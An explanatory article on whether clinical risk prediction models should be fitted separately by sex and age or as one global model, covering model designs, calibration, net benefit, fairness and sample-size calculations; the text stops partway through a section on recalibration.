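# Separate clinical prediction models by sex and age, or one model for everyone: accuracy, fairness and how to choose

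## Risk models, and five ways they can use sex and age

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as having a disease now or suffering a heart attack within ten years. Hospitals use these probabilities to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Duke University Health System in North Carolina that estimates the probability that an adult will die during a hospital stay. The model uses 57 items recorded in the electronic health record between the patient's arrival and the order to admit: 33 laboratory tests, 10 medication items, 9 vital signs and 5 demographic facts. The researchers fitted it to 43,180 past hospitalizations with known outcomes.

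During a two-month trial on live records, the model scored new admissions at five each morning, but the team did not show clinicians the scores. In the first planned use, a doctor would review a list of patients ranked by risk and consider those near the top for a palliative care consultation, which they might otherwise receive late or never. Brajer and colleagues ruled out using the score to ration intensive care, because it estimates patients' risk under the usual treatment. They cite an earlier pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to protect against death because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used that model to decide who needed less care, it could have withdrawn the treatment that was lowering these patients' risk.

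Nearly every health record includes the patient's sex and age, and anyone building a model like Duke's has to decide whether and how to use them. The decision matters most when the same test result means different things for different patients.

### Five designs

The options are easiest to see in logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It has the form logit(p) = a + b·x, where p is the predicted probability, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), x is the list of the patient's measurements, b is the list of their weights, and the intercept a sets the baseline.

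In an invented example, the only predictor of death is lactate (x), a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. The risk of death, p, is given by logit(p) = −4 + 0.3x in men and logit(p) = −4.5 + 0.5x in women. At a lactate of 1, the risk is higher for a man (2.4%) than for a woman (1.8%), but at a lactate of 4 it is higher for a woman (7.6%) than for a man (5.7%). The designs below differ in how much of such a pattern they can represent. The letter s stands for the patient's stratum, a group of patients defined by sex, age band or both, and a global model is one model fitted to patients from all strata.

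| Design | Formula | Coefficients with 20 predictors and two strata |
|---|---|---|
| Blind global model | logit(p) = a + b·x | 21 |
| Aware global model | logit(p) = aₛ + b·x | 22 |
| Global model with interactions | logit(p) = aₛ + b·x + dₛ·z, where z holds a few chosen predictors | 22, plus one for each chosen predictor |
| Partially pooled model | logit(p) = aₛ + (b + dₛ)·x, with a penalty on dₛ | 62, many of them at or near zero |
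| Separate models | logit(p) = aₛ + bₛ·x, each stratum fitted alone | 42 |

A blind global model does not take sex or age as inputs, but both still affect its predictions indirectly because they are correlated with other inputs. For example, CHARGE-AF, a score for the five-year risk of the heart rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, has no sex input. It does use height and weight, according to *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022), and these differ on average between women and men.

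An aware global model takes sex and age as inputs. In its simplest form, each stratum gets its own intercept, which shifts everyone in the stratum by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Such a model can make women's risk lower than men's at every lactate level, or higher at every level, but not lower at some levels and higher at others. Its predictions can be less accurate for a group than those of a model that leaves out sex and age. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives a constructed example with 101 patients, in which all the young men and old women have a condition and none of the young women and old men do. A linear classifier with one term for sex and another for age cannot represent that pattern. The best such classifier makes far fewer errors overall than a blind classifier, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the blind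 one classifies correctly. Giving each combination of sex and age its own intercept would fix this example, but each predictor would still have the same weight for everyone.

An interaction term relaxes that restriction by letting a predictor's effect differ by sex or age within one model. Modellers add one where they have some reason to expect a difference, so they might include an interaction between sex and lactate but not between sex and sodium. If they leave out an interaction where a predictor's effect does differ by sex, the single coefficient becomes a weighted average of the two sex-specific ones, as Buckley, Doherty and colleagues note in *Statistical Approaches for Estimating Sex-Specific Effects in Endocrine Disruptors Research*.

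Partial pooling removes the need to pick the interactions by hand. Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, write each stratum's weights as a shared part plus a deviation, b + dₛ, and fit all of them together while penalizing the size of each part. They use the lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. A deviation stays nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. When the penalty on deviations is very large, every dₛ is zero and the strata share one set of weights. When the penalty on the shared part is very large, b is zero and each stratum has its own model. Ollier and Viallon developed the method because one model for all strata tends to underfit and one model per stratum tends to overfit. They also avoid the common shortcut of naming one stratum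 the reference and writing the others' weights as differences from it. With that shortcut, how well the lasso picks out the real differences between strata depends on which stratum is the reference, and that choice is usually arbitrary.

Separate models share nothing between strata. Some widely used scores take this form. For example, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart attack and stroke have separate equations for women and men and for Black and White patients.

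The distinctions between these approaches are less clear for methods other than regression. Duke's model consists, in principle, of several hundred or more decision trees, each sorting patients through a series of yes-or-no splits. If sex is among the inputs, a tree can split on sex and then on lactate, which amounts to an interaction that nobody specified. An aware global model built from trees can therefore express most of what separate models can, and splitting the data by sex is like forcing every tree to split on sex first.

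### Separate models as one model with every interaction

Separate models look like a different kind of thing from a global model, but in logistic regression they are a special case of one. Let F equal 1 for women and 0 for men, and give every predictor an interaction with F:

logit(p) = a + c·F + b·x + d·(F × x)

The formula simplifies to a + b·x for men (F = 0) and (a + c) + (b + d)·x for women (F = 1). The invented lactate equations combine into −4 − 0.5F + 0.3x + 0.2(F × x), and setting F to 0 or 1 gives exactly the original equation for men or women.

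The single model and two separate models also give the same fitted numbers. Logistic regression picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, which means maximizing a sum with one term per patient. The men's terms depend only on a and b, and the women's depend only on a + c and b + d. Because c and d are free, a + c and b + d can take any values, whatever a and b are. Maximizing the total therefore means maximizing the men's and women's parts separately, as two separate models do.

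Gould's *Chow tests* shows the same equivalence for linear regression, using the prices of 74 cars in two groups. When the groups are modelled separately, the coefficient on a car's weight is 3.518 in one and 0.053 in the other. The joint model gives 3.518 for the first group and a difference of −3.465 for the second, which adds up to the same 0.053. Only the standard errors change, because the joint linear model assumes one residual variance for both groups. Logistic regression has no such variance, so this difference does not arise there. Buckley and colleagues show that the agreement between joint and separate models depends on including an interaction between sex and *every* covariate. If only the exposure of interest has one, the results can differ from those of separate models.

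Splitting therefore includes all possible interactions, without shrinking any of them. Writing the split models as a single model with interactions lets a team test whether the d terms differ from zero, or keep some and drop others. The two forms are exactly equivalent for unpenalised fits with the same predictors in each stratum. If a team adds a penalty, or selects variables separately for women and men, they can give different predictions.

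### Measuring the predictions

Comparing these designs requires several measures because a model can do well on one and badly on another. In another invented example, 30 patients die in hospital out of 1,000 admissions.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The 30 patients who died and the 970 survivors form 29,100 pairs. If the patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 24,735 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though doctors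 could not use the resulting numbers.

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, reveals that failure. If the predicted risks of the 1,000 patients add up to 25 deaths and 30 occur, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.2 and the model underestimates risk on average. A good overall ratio can hide poor calibration in subgroups. If the model predicts 10 deaths among women and 20 among men, and 15 of each die, the overall ratio is 1.0, but the ratio is 1.5 for women and 0.75 for men. Averages can also mislead within a subgroup, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting observed frequencies against predicted risks across the whole range, and they suggest doing so by subgroup where fairness is at issue.

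Hospitals usually act on predictions by setting a decision threshold and flagging or treating patients whose predicted risk is at or above it. Suppose the threshold is 4% and the model flags 120 of the 1,000 patients, 18 of whom die. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 18 of 30, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 102 of 970, or 10.5%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. In Duke's figures for a hospital admitting 100 patients a day, a threshold of 1% flags 88% of the patients who die and produces about 40 alerts a day, while a threshold of 10% flags 44% and produces about 5.

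Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about consequences. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each needed one. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable for choosing more extensive surgery.

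Net benefit puts that judgement into the score:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. At 4% the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/24, so the net benefit in the example is 0.018 − 0.102/24, or about 0.014. This is equivalent to finding 14 of the 30 dying patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores 0.030 − 0.970/24, about −0.010, so here the model is better than either. Net benefit can never exceed the share of patients who have the outcome, and that share may differ between women and men. Net benefit is therefore much better suited to comparing two models on the same women than to comparing women with men.

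### Sex and age as splitting variables

Health records usually list sex as one of two categories, so splitting by sex takes one decision and often leaves each model with about half the data. In Duke's study, men accounted for 45.9% of the hospitalizations. Recorded sex is often the sex assigned at birth from visible anatomy, which *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (2026) treats as only one part of sex, alongside chromosomes, hormones and legal status. Gender is a social construct that includes a person's identity and expression, and it may differ from the recorded sex. A hospital running separate models also needs a rule for patients whose recorded sex is missing or does not fit either category.

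Age is continuous, and biology does not change abruptly at 65. A team that splits by age has to choose how many bands to make and where to cut, and two patients born a week apart may then get different formulas and noticeably different risks. A global model with an interaction between age and a predictor avoids this jump by letting the predictor's effect change gradually with age. Splitting also requires many more coefficients. Three age bands crossed with sex make six strata, and with 20 predictors the separate models need 126 coefficients, including intercepts.

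Age is also a strong predictor. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* reports it among the important predictors of in-hospital death for emergency admissions, and Kartoun and colleagues show that the incidence of both atrial fibrillation and cardiovascular disease rises with age. Splitting by age therefore divides the outcomes unevenly, and a model for young adults may be fitted to thousands of patients but only a handful of deaths. Age still varies within each band, so each model normally needs it as a predictor.

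Narrow age bands also affect the AUROC, which is calculated from pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. Across all adults, many pairs differ widely in age, such as an 85-year-old who died and a 30-year-old who survived, and age alone ranks most of these correctly. Among patients over 75 there are no such pairs, so the AUROC can be much lower than across all adults even though each patient's prediction is the same. A fair comparison of designs therefore uses the same patients in the same age band.

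### Good predictions, equal predictions and fair treatment

People arguing about separate models often treat three questions as one: whether predictions for each group are as good as they could be, whether they are equally good across groups, and whether the groups are treated fairly as a result.

To find out whether older women get the best predictions available, we can compare different models on that same group. Suriyakumar and colleagues set a minimum standard for this, which they call fair use. A group's predictions should be at least as good when the model uses its group information as when it doesn't, and at least as good as they would be if the model labelled its members as another group. For women, this includes checking whether they would get better predictions if they were labelled as men, but it doesn't involve how well the model predicts for men.

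Testing whether a model predicts equally well for different groups means holding the model fixed and comparing the groups, and even perfectly accurate risk estimates can produce large gaps. Suppose patients' records can only separate those with a 1% risk of death from those with a 10% risk, and both figures are exactly right. Of 1,000 younger patients, 100 are at 10%; of 1,000 older patients, 500 are. A 4% threshold flags everyone at 10%. Among the younger patients, it catches 10 of 19 expected deaths, a sensitivity of 53%, with a false-positive rate of 9%. Among the older patients, it catches 50 of 55, or 91%, with a false-positive rate of 48%. No other model using the same records could improve the estimates for either group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, explain that we should expect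 such differences in error rates wherever the distribution of risk differs between groups. A developer can force the rates closer together, but Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that one way to do this is to make predictions worse for the group the model had served well.

Fair treatment depends on how the hospital uses the scores and on whether the recorded outcome means the same thing in every group. Pfohl and colleagues show that one threshold gives every group its highest net benefit if the model is calibrated in every group and a correct or mistaken intervention has the same consequences in each. Their argument assumes that the record captures the outcome equally well for everyone. Death in hospital nearly meets that condition, but a diagnosis may not. If doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men, the records contain label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs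 between groups. A model can then match the recorded diagnoses perfectly in both sexes and still leave more women than men without treatment they need, whether the hospital fits one formula or two.

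## When separate models should help, and how many patients they need

A global model estimates each coefficient from all the patients, so the estimate changes little from one sample to the next. But if a predictor's effect differs between women and men, the shared coefficient is wrong for at least one sex, and collecting more patients does not correct it. Separate models remove this systematic error, or bias, but add random error, or variance, because each coefficient is estimated from fewer patients. Which error is larger depends on how much the groups differ and how many patients each has.

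### The break-even difference for one coefficient

Suppose a predictor's true coefficient is β₁ in group 1 and β₂ in group 2, and call the difference d. The groups have n₁ and n₂ patients, N in total. An estimate from n patients has variance s²/n, where s is larger when the data are noisier. If a team fits group 1 alone, its estimate is right on average, and the expected squared error is just the variance:

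separate: s²/n₁

A pooled estimate averages the two groups in proportion to their sizes. Its variance is only s²/N, but its average value is (n₁β₁ + n₂β₂)/N, which misses β₁ by d × n₂/N. For group 1 the expected squared error is therefore

pooled: s²/N + d² × (n₂/N)²

The separate estimate wins when d² × (n₂/N)² is larger than s²/n₁ − s²/N, which equals s² × n₂/(n₁N). Multiplying both sides by (N/n₂)² gives

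d² > s² × N/(n₁n₂) = s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Swapping the two groups leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the break-even difference is the same for both, however unequal their sizes. With s = 1 and groups of 500 and 4,500, it is √(1/500 + 1/4,500), or about 0.047. The stakes, however, are far from equal:

| True difference d | Group of 500, pooled | Group of 500, separate | Group of 4,500, pooled | Group of 4,500, separate |
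|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00020 | 0.00200 | 0.00020 | 0.00022 |
| 0.047 | 0.00200 | 0.00200 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 0.1 | 0.00830 | 0.00200 | 0.00030 | 0.00022 |

The choice between pooling and splitting affects the small group more than the large one. If the groups do not differ, splitting multiplies the small group's squared error by ten and raises the large group's by about 11%. If they differ by 0.1, pooling makes the small group's squared error about four times as large as it would be with separate estimates, and the large group's about a third larger.

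The quantity s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) is also the variance of the difference between the two separate estimates. Splitting therefore helps when the true difference exceeds one standard error of the estimated difference. But the team can only estimate the true difference, and when it is zero, the estimate still exceeds one standard error about 32% of the time. Two fitted coefficients that look different are therefore weak evidence for splitting.

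Setting s = 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but s is much larger for rare outcomes. In logistic regression, each patient contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the risk. For a predictor measured in standard deviations with a modest effect, s² is roughly 1/(p(1 − p)). If 4% of patients die, s is about 5.1, and the break-even difference for groups of 500 and 4,500 rises to 0.24 on the log-odds scale. The predictor's odds ratio would have to be about 27% higher in one group than in the other for separate estimates to be worthwhile.

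Having many predictors makes it even harder for separate models to help, because splitting the data adds variance to every coefficient. If the predictors are uncorrelated, their errors add up, and splitting improves accuracy only when the average d² across all of them exceeds the break-even. Suppose only 2 of 20 predictors have effects that differ between groups. Each of those two effects would have to differ by √10 times the single-predictor figure, or about 0.76 in this example. A global model with interactions for those two predictors would avoid the added variance on the other 18, provided the team knew which two to choose.

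### The benefit of splitting with unlimited data

As n₁ and n₂ grow, the break-even difference shrinks towards zero, and eventually any real difference justifies splitting. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, worked out how much there is to gain in that limit. Let L₀(h) and L₁(h) be the average errors of a model h in groups 0 and 1. Their benefit-of-splitting is

ε = minₕ max{L₀(h), L₁(h)} − max{minₕ L₀(h), minₕ L₁(h)}

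The first term is the worse-off group's error under one blind global model, chosen to make that error as small as possible. The second term is the worse-off group's error when each group gets its own best model. The difference cannot be negative, because either group could use the best blind model as its own. Each group's own best model is therefore at least as good for that group, and the larger of the two errors cannot rise.

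The benefit of separate models depends on how far the two groups' true risks differ at the same measurements and how much the groups' measurements overlap. Suppose, using the invented lactate equations, that half of each sex has a lactate of 1 and half has a lactate of 4. At 4, the true risk is 5.7% for men and 7.6% for women. A blind model must give both sexes the same prediction, and the midpoint keeps the larger of the two errors as small as possible. With midpoint predictions at both lactate levels, the average error is 0.6 percentage points in each sex, which separate models remove completely. If instead every woman has a lactate of 1 and every man a lactate of 4, a blind model can be right for everybody by predicting 1.8% at the lower level and 5.7% at the higher one, because each level occurs in only one sex.

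Wang and colleagues prove the general result. If the groups have identical distributions of measurements, separate models reduce absolute error by exactly half the average gap between the groups' true risks. If the groups have the same risk at every measurement, or their measurements never overlap, separate models have no benefit. Splitting therefore helps most when women and men have similar measurements but the same values imply different risks.

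This theory compares separate models with a *blind* model, so it offers only limited support for separate models. Once sex is an input, no woman's inputs match a man's, so there is no overlap and the benefit of splitting is zero. The same is true of age bands if exact age is an input. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible aware global model can match separate models. A large benefit-of-splitting is therefore a reason to use sex or age in some form, but interactions within one model may capture all of that benefit.

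Another of their examples shows that the gain from splitting depends on how flexible the model is. One group's measurements centre on −μ, and its members have the outcome when their value is above −μ. The other group's centre on μ, and its members have the outcome when their value is below μ. A blind classifier with a single cut-off misclassifies at least half of one group, but one that can flag a range, from −μ to μ, gets almost everyone right when μ is large. The gain from splitting is therefore one half with the single cut-off and close to zero with the range. Logistic regression without interactions is a restricted model in this sense, even when it includes sex. Dwork and colleagues' earlier "cost of coupling" fits that case better because it compares separate classifiers with one that takes the group as an input, but it describes the worst possible population, not a hospital's actual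 patients.

Wang and colleagues also tested the theory on 40 public datasets, using the first two-valued column in each to define the groups. Splitting helped little where the best classifiers for the two groups mostly agreed. It helped a lot in the two datasets where the groups had different best classifiers but similar records. Where both classifiers and records differed, splitting always improved logistic regression noticeably but sometimes did little for decision trees seven levels deep, which is expected if a flexible blind model can recover much of the benefit. The experiment supports the theory about overlap and flexibility, but it does not test small clinical strata, because the groups were defined by arbitrary columns and had 8,000 to 10,000 records each.

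With a finite sample, the benefit of separate models can be negative, because the smaller group's model may overfit. Wang and colleagues' bounds for this case include an allowance for chance that depends on the model's complexity and the smaller group's size. This allowance is too large for planning. For a linear classifier with 20 predictors, at 95% confidence, it is about 3.3 when the smaller group has 500 patients, although the error cannot exceed 1. It falls below 0.1 only when that group has about 1.1 million patients.

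The choice to score the worse-off group also matters. If a team instead averages the error over all patients, the gain from splitting is at most the smaller group's share of patients times the average gap in true risk within that group. Even a large improvement for a group with 10% of the patients may therefore hardly change the average error.

### The minimum number of patients in each stratum

Planning the sample size for a stratum requires a more precise calculation. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, start from the most familiar symptom of overfitting: predictions for new patients are too extreme. Multiplying all the fitted coefficients by a shrinkage factor S below 1 corrects this. Riley and colleagues recommend collecting enough patients to expect an S of at least 0.9, which means the coefficients need shrinking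 by no more than 10%.

A standard estimate of the factor is S = 1 − p/LR. Here p is the number of predictor coefficients, and LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, a measure of how much better the model fits than one with only an intercept. Useless predictors add about 1 each to LR by chance, so p/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that is noise. Two further relations bring in the number of patients n: LR = −n × ln(1 − R²/S), and R² is the fit to expect in new patients. Substituting and solving for n gives

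n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

The count p must include every coefficient the team considers, even for predictors it later drops. A category with three or more levels counts more than once, as does a curved effect. R² is the Cox–Snell R², a version of "variance explained" for yes-or-no outcomes, and its ceiling is below 1. If a share φ of patients have the outcome, the ceiling is

max R² = 1 − (φ^φ × (1 − φ)^(1 − φ))²

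The maximum possible Cox-Snell R² is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.11 when 1% do. A team should take the expected R² from an earlier model of the same outcome if there is one. Otherwise, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming that R² is 15% of the maximum.

In a Stanford cohort, 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 30 died, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 90. A separate model for the younger group with 20 predictors would need about 15,070 patients. The maximum possible R² for that group is 0.0791, and 15% of that is 0.0119. With S = 0.9, R²/S is 0.0132 and ln(1 − 0.0132) is −0.01327. Multiplying by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.001327, and 20 divided by 0.001327 is about 15,070.

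| | Ages 18 to 30 | Ages 75 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 0.69% | 4.08% |
| Ceiling of R² | 0.0791 | 0.2889 |
| Assumed R², 15% of the ceiling | 0.0119 | 0.0433 |
| Patients needed for 20 predictors | 15,067 | 4,053 |
| Deaths expected among them | 104 | 165 |
| Patients needed for 200 predictors | 150,669 | 40,528 |

The younger stratum needs almost four times as many patients, even though it needs fewer deaths. Under an old rule of thumb, ten outcomes per predictor, each stratum would need 200 deaths. The number of patients needed is proportional to the number of predictors, p. A logistic regression with one coefficient for each of the 57 items in Duke's model would need about 42,900 patients in the younger stratum alone. Duke's researchers had 43,180 hospitalizations for adults of all ages.

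Riley and colleagues set two other criteria, but neither changes these figures. The first is that the apparent and true fit differ by no more than 5% of the ceiling. When R² is 15% of the ceiling, an S of 0.75 meets this criterion at any death rate. The second is that the overall risk is estimated precisely. Their usual margin of five percentage points is too wide to be useful when 0.69% of patients die, but even a margin of 0.2 points requires only about 6,600 patients.

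The assumed R² matters much more. For predictors that directly measure the process behind the outcome, such as the physiology of intensive care patients who may die within 48 hours, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming an R² of 50% of its maximum possible value. The limit on apparent fit then requires an S of 0.91, and the totals for 20 predictors drop to about 4,950 younger and 1,270 older patients. A model of death in hospital that uses vital signs and laboratory tests falls between the 15% and 50% defaults. The 15% assumption was cautious in the simulations in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*. When all ten predictors truly mattered, the fitted models achieved a higher R² than assumed in all 500 repetitions.

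If a stratum is too small, the team can use fewer predictors or accept more overfitting. Under the 15% assumption, 5,000 patients aged 18 to 30 support six predictors. With 20 predictors, the expected shrinkage factor (S) drops to about 0.75. Riley and colleagues advise against accepting a lower S or assuming a higher R² to justify the sample size. They recommend using earlier evidence to choose a shorter list of predictors. The team can also use methods that share information between strata.

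### Reasons to collect more than the minimum

The formula recommends too few patients when a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients very well. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) explains that the formula relies on an approximation, which assumes that p(1 − p) varies little between patients. When predicted risks are widely spread, the approximation overstates how well calibrated the model will be. The lower totals from the 50% assumption are therefore the least reliable, because strong predictors spread the risks out.

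Missing data are a more common problem in health records, where a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated 240 scenarios in which between 10% and 60% of patients lacked at least one predictor value. Models built on the standard minimum number of patients often overfitted by more than the intended 10%, and in some scenarios they needed twice as many patients to match models built on complete data. Doubling the minimum would raise the requirement for the younger stratum to about 30,000 patients. The increase needed may also differ between strata, for example if doctors order fewer tests for young adults.

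The formula also aims for good calibration on average across the samples a team might have drawn. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an assurance criterion, which requires enough patients for the model to reach its target with a high probability, such as 80%. The distinction matters more with separate models because each is developed on its own sample. If six strata each independently have an 80% chance of an adequate model, the chance that all six are adequate is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

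To judge whether collecting more data is worthwhile, a team can estimate how much net benefit the data would add. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) describes a method that resamples the existing data many times and treats the model fitted to each resample as the truth. For each resample, the method simulates a further batch of patients from that model, refits the original model with the new batch included, and records how much the resulting decisions improve. A team can run the calculation within one stratum to see whether another 5,000 patients would change enough decisions to matter. The gain cannot exceed the net benefit that a perfectly known model would add.

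### Precision for individuals and small groups

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give unreliable predictions for particular patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, provide a way to check this before fitting anything. The team specifies the main predictors, how they are distributed among patients, and a plausible model. From these it calculates I, the average information that one patient contributes about the coefficients. For a new patient with predictor values x, the variance of the predicted log-odds is then

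x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Log-odds intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size. If a stratum holds a quarter of the patients and has a similar mix of predictors and risks, its separate model will give intervals about twice as wide as those of a blind global model.

Their main example predicts acute kidney injury from nine predictors in 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston. The earlier criteria require only 511 patients. With that many, the 95% intervals around individual risks would be 17 percentage points wide on average, and a patient whose true risk is 20% would typically have an interval from about 10% to 40%. With all 20,413 patients, the average width is under 3 points.

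How much precision a hospital needs depends on the decision. In a second example, which predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the model needs at least 453 patients, but keeping everyone's interval within 10 percentage points would take 9,126. Riley and colleagues still consider 453 adequate if doctors start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, because few patients' intervals would cross that threshold by much unless their risk was already close to it. For a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224 patients.

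The most instructive result on small groups concerns ethnicity, but the same arithmetic applies to groups defined by sex or age. The kidney model without ethnicity needs at least 511 patients, and at that size the intervals average 17 points wide for both Asian and White patients. Adding ethnicity raises the minimum to 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian. Their intervals would average 35 points, against 13 for White patients. The overall average would still be 17, which hides the gap. This model estimates only a separate intercept for each ethnic group, whereas a separate model for Asian patients would have to estimate all nine predictor effects from those 20 people.

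The equal widths in the model without ethnicity do not prove that its predictions are equally good, because the intervals are calculated on the assumption that the model is correct. If Asian and White patients with the same predictor values have different risks, a model that omits ethnicity gives Asian patients a narrow interval around the wrong risk. Riley and colleagues accept that precision is only part of fairness. Later papers in the same series extend the method to time-to-event outcomes (Riley and colleagues) and continuous outcomes (Whittle, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

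Interval widths can be hard to explain to patients and doctors. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, convert them into a number of similar patients. They ask how many people exactly like this patient one would have to observe directly to know the risk equally well. For logistic regression the answer is approximately

n* = 1 / (V × p(1 − p))

where V is the variance of the predicted log-odds and p the predicted risk. They illustrate it with 1,214 heart attack patients, 28 of whom arrived in shock. In a linear regression on age and shock, the effective sample size for patients in shock is between 25 and 28. In the logistic model for death within 30 days it ranges from 22 to 56. Adding shock to a model that had used only age slightly increased the effective sample size for most patients without shock and cut it sharply for those with it, while probably bringing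 their predictions closer to the truth.

The measure also gives a quick estimate of how much precision is lost by splitting. In linear regression, the harmonic mean of the effective sample sizes is the number of patients divided by the number of coefficients. With 20 predictors and an intercept, a blind global model fitted to 5,000 patients has a mean of 238. Separate models for groups of 4,500 and 500 have means of 214 and 24. The large group loses little, but a typical member of the small group gets a prediction only about as precise as an average of 24 direct observations. Values for logistic regression must be interpreted more carefully, because they rise towards infinity as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, even for unusual patients about whom the data provide little information.

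### How far the formulas apply to machine learning

These calculations assume regression fitted by maximum likelihood. A boosted tree model like Duke's has no fixed number of coefficients to enter as p, and counting its inputs instead understates its complexity because it can build curves and interactions from each one. Riley and colleagues (2025) leave such methods to further research, but note that in earlier work they were often less stable than regression and so needed more data. The regression figure is therefore best treated as a minimum for a stratum that will get its own tree model.

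*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* warns that, even for regression, the individual-level approximation works poorly when there are few outcomes or many coefficients relative to outcomes. A young stratum with 100 deaths and 200 candidate predictors has both problems.

Simulation avoids most of these assumptions. The procedure in *A general sample size framework* draws a development sample of a chosen size, fits the planned model, applies it to the whole target population and repeats these steps thousands of times. It works for random forests and for ordinary and penalized regression, and it can be used to estimate fairness, net benefit and calibration. The results are only as realistic as the simulated patients. For example, if the simulated risks contain no interactions between predictors, a forest will seem to have no advantage over regression.

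A hospital that already has records can instead plot a learning curve, which Shamsutdinova and colleagues describe as performance as a function of sample size. The hospital fits the model to growing random subsets of a stratum and tests each version on the same held-out patients from that stratum. If performance is still improving when the model is fitted to all the patients available for fitting, the stratum has too little data for that method. Extending the curve beyond the available data is riskier because such extrapolations have had mixed accuracy.

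## Building the candidate models

All candidates should use the same development patients, outcome definition and list of possible predictors. Otherwise, a difference in performance could come from something other than the design. The candidates below are ordered roughly from fewest to most group-specific coefficients.

### Sex, smooth age terms and chosen interactions

The simplest aware global model has one coefficient for sex and a smooth curve for age. The curve is often a spline, which is made of short polynomial pieces that join without kinks. A spline usually takes three or four coefficients and lets risk rise slowly before 50, for example, and steeply after 70. The team fits all the coefficients together by maximum likelihood. Because the model adds the sex and age terms on the log-odds scale, the age curves for women and men have the same shape on that scale and are a fixed distance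 apart.

As the earlier example with 101 patients showed, such a model can misjudge a group when sex and age interact. The error can also be easy to miss. Suppose a hospital follows 1,000 people in each of four groups for ten years and counts heart attacks. Younger women have far fewer than younger men, but older women and older men have the same number. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses two age bands instead of a curve: logit(p) = a + c·F + e·O, where F is 1 for women and O is 1 for older people. Three coefficients cannot reproduce these four risks, and maximum likelihood settles on a compromise:

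| Group | Observed heart attacks per 1,000 | Predicted per 1,000 | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40 | 27.4 | 1.46 |
| Younger women | 10 | 22.6 | 0.44 |
| Older men | 150 | 162.6 | 0.92 |
| Older women | 150 | 137.4 | 1.09 |

The model predicts more than twice the actual risk for younger women, and a 2% threshold would flag all of them. Checking calibration by sex and then by age would miss the error, because logistic regression with these terms always matches the observed totals for women, men, younger people and older people in the development data. The error shows up only when calibration is checked for each sex within each age band. Adding a coefficient for F × O corrects the error in this example. With a smooth age curve, sex needs an interaction with every term of the curve, which adds three or four coefficients.

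Suriyakumar and colleagues report a similar pattern in 1,152 patients assessed for sleep apnoea. Adding terms for sex and age band to a logistic regression cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% in women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% in men under 30. These increases amount to about three extra errors among the 123 women and one among the 49 men, although the researchers report that the effects also appeared in test data.

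A team should add interactions between sex or age and the other predictors more sparingly. If it tests 20 of them at the 5% level and none is real, one will be statistically significant on average. Real interactions that reach significance also tend to look larger than they are. Drawing up a short list beforehand from physiology or earlier studies avoids most of these errors, but it may leave out an interaction that matters.

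### Recalibrating a global model within each stratum

A team can also leave a finished global model alone and correct its output. If q is the model's predicted risk, the smallest correction adds one number per stratum to the log-odds:

logit(p) = αₛ + logit(q)

Suppose the model predicts 10 deaths among women and 15 occur. An αₛ of about 0.41 closes the gap by raising a predicted risk of 1% to 1.5% and one of 10% to 14.3%. The next step up, logistic recalibration, also fits a slope:

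logit(p) = αₛ + βₛ × logit(q)

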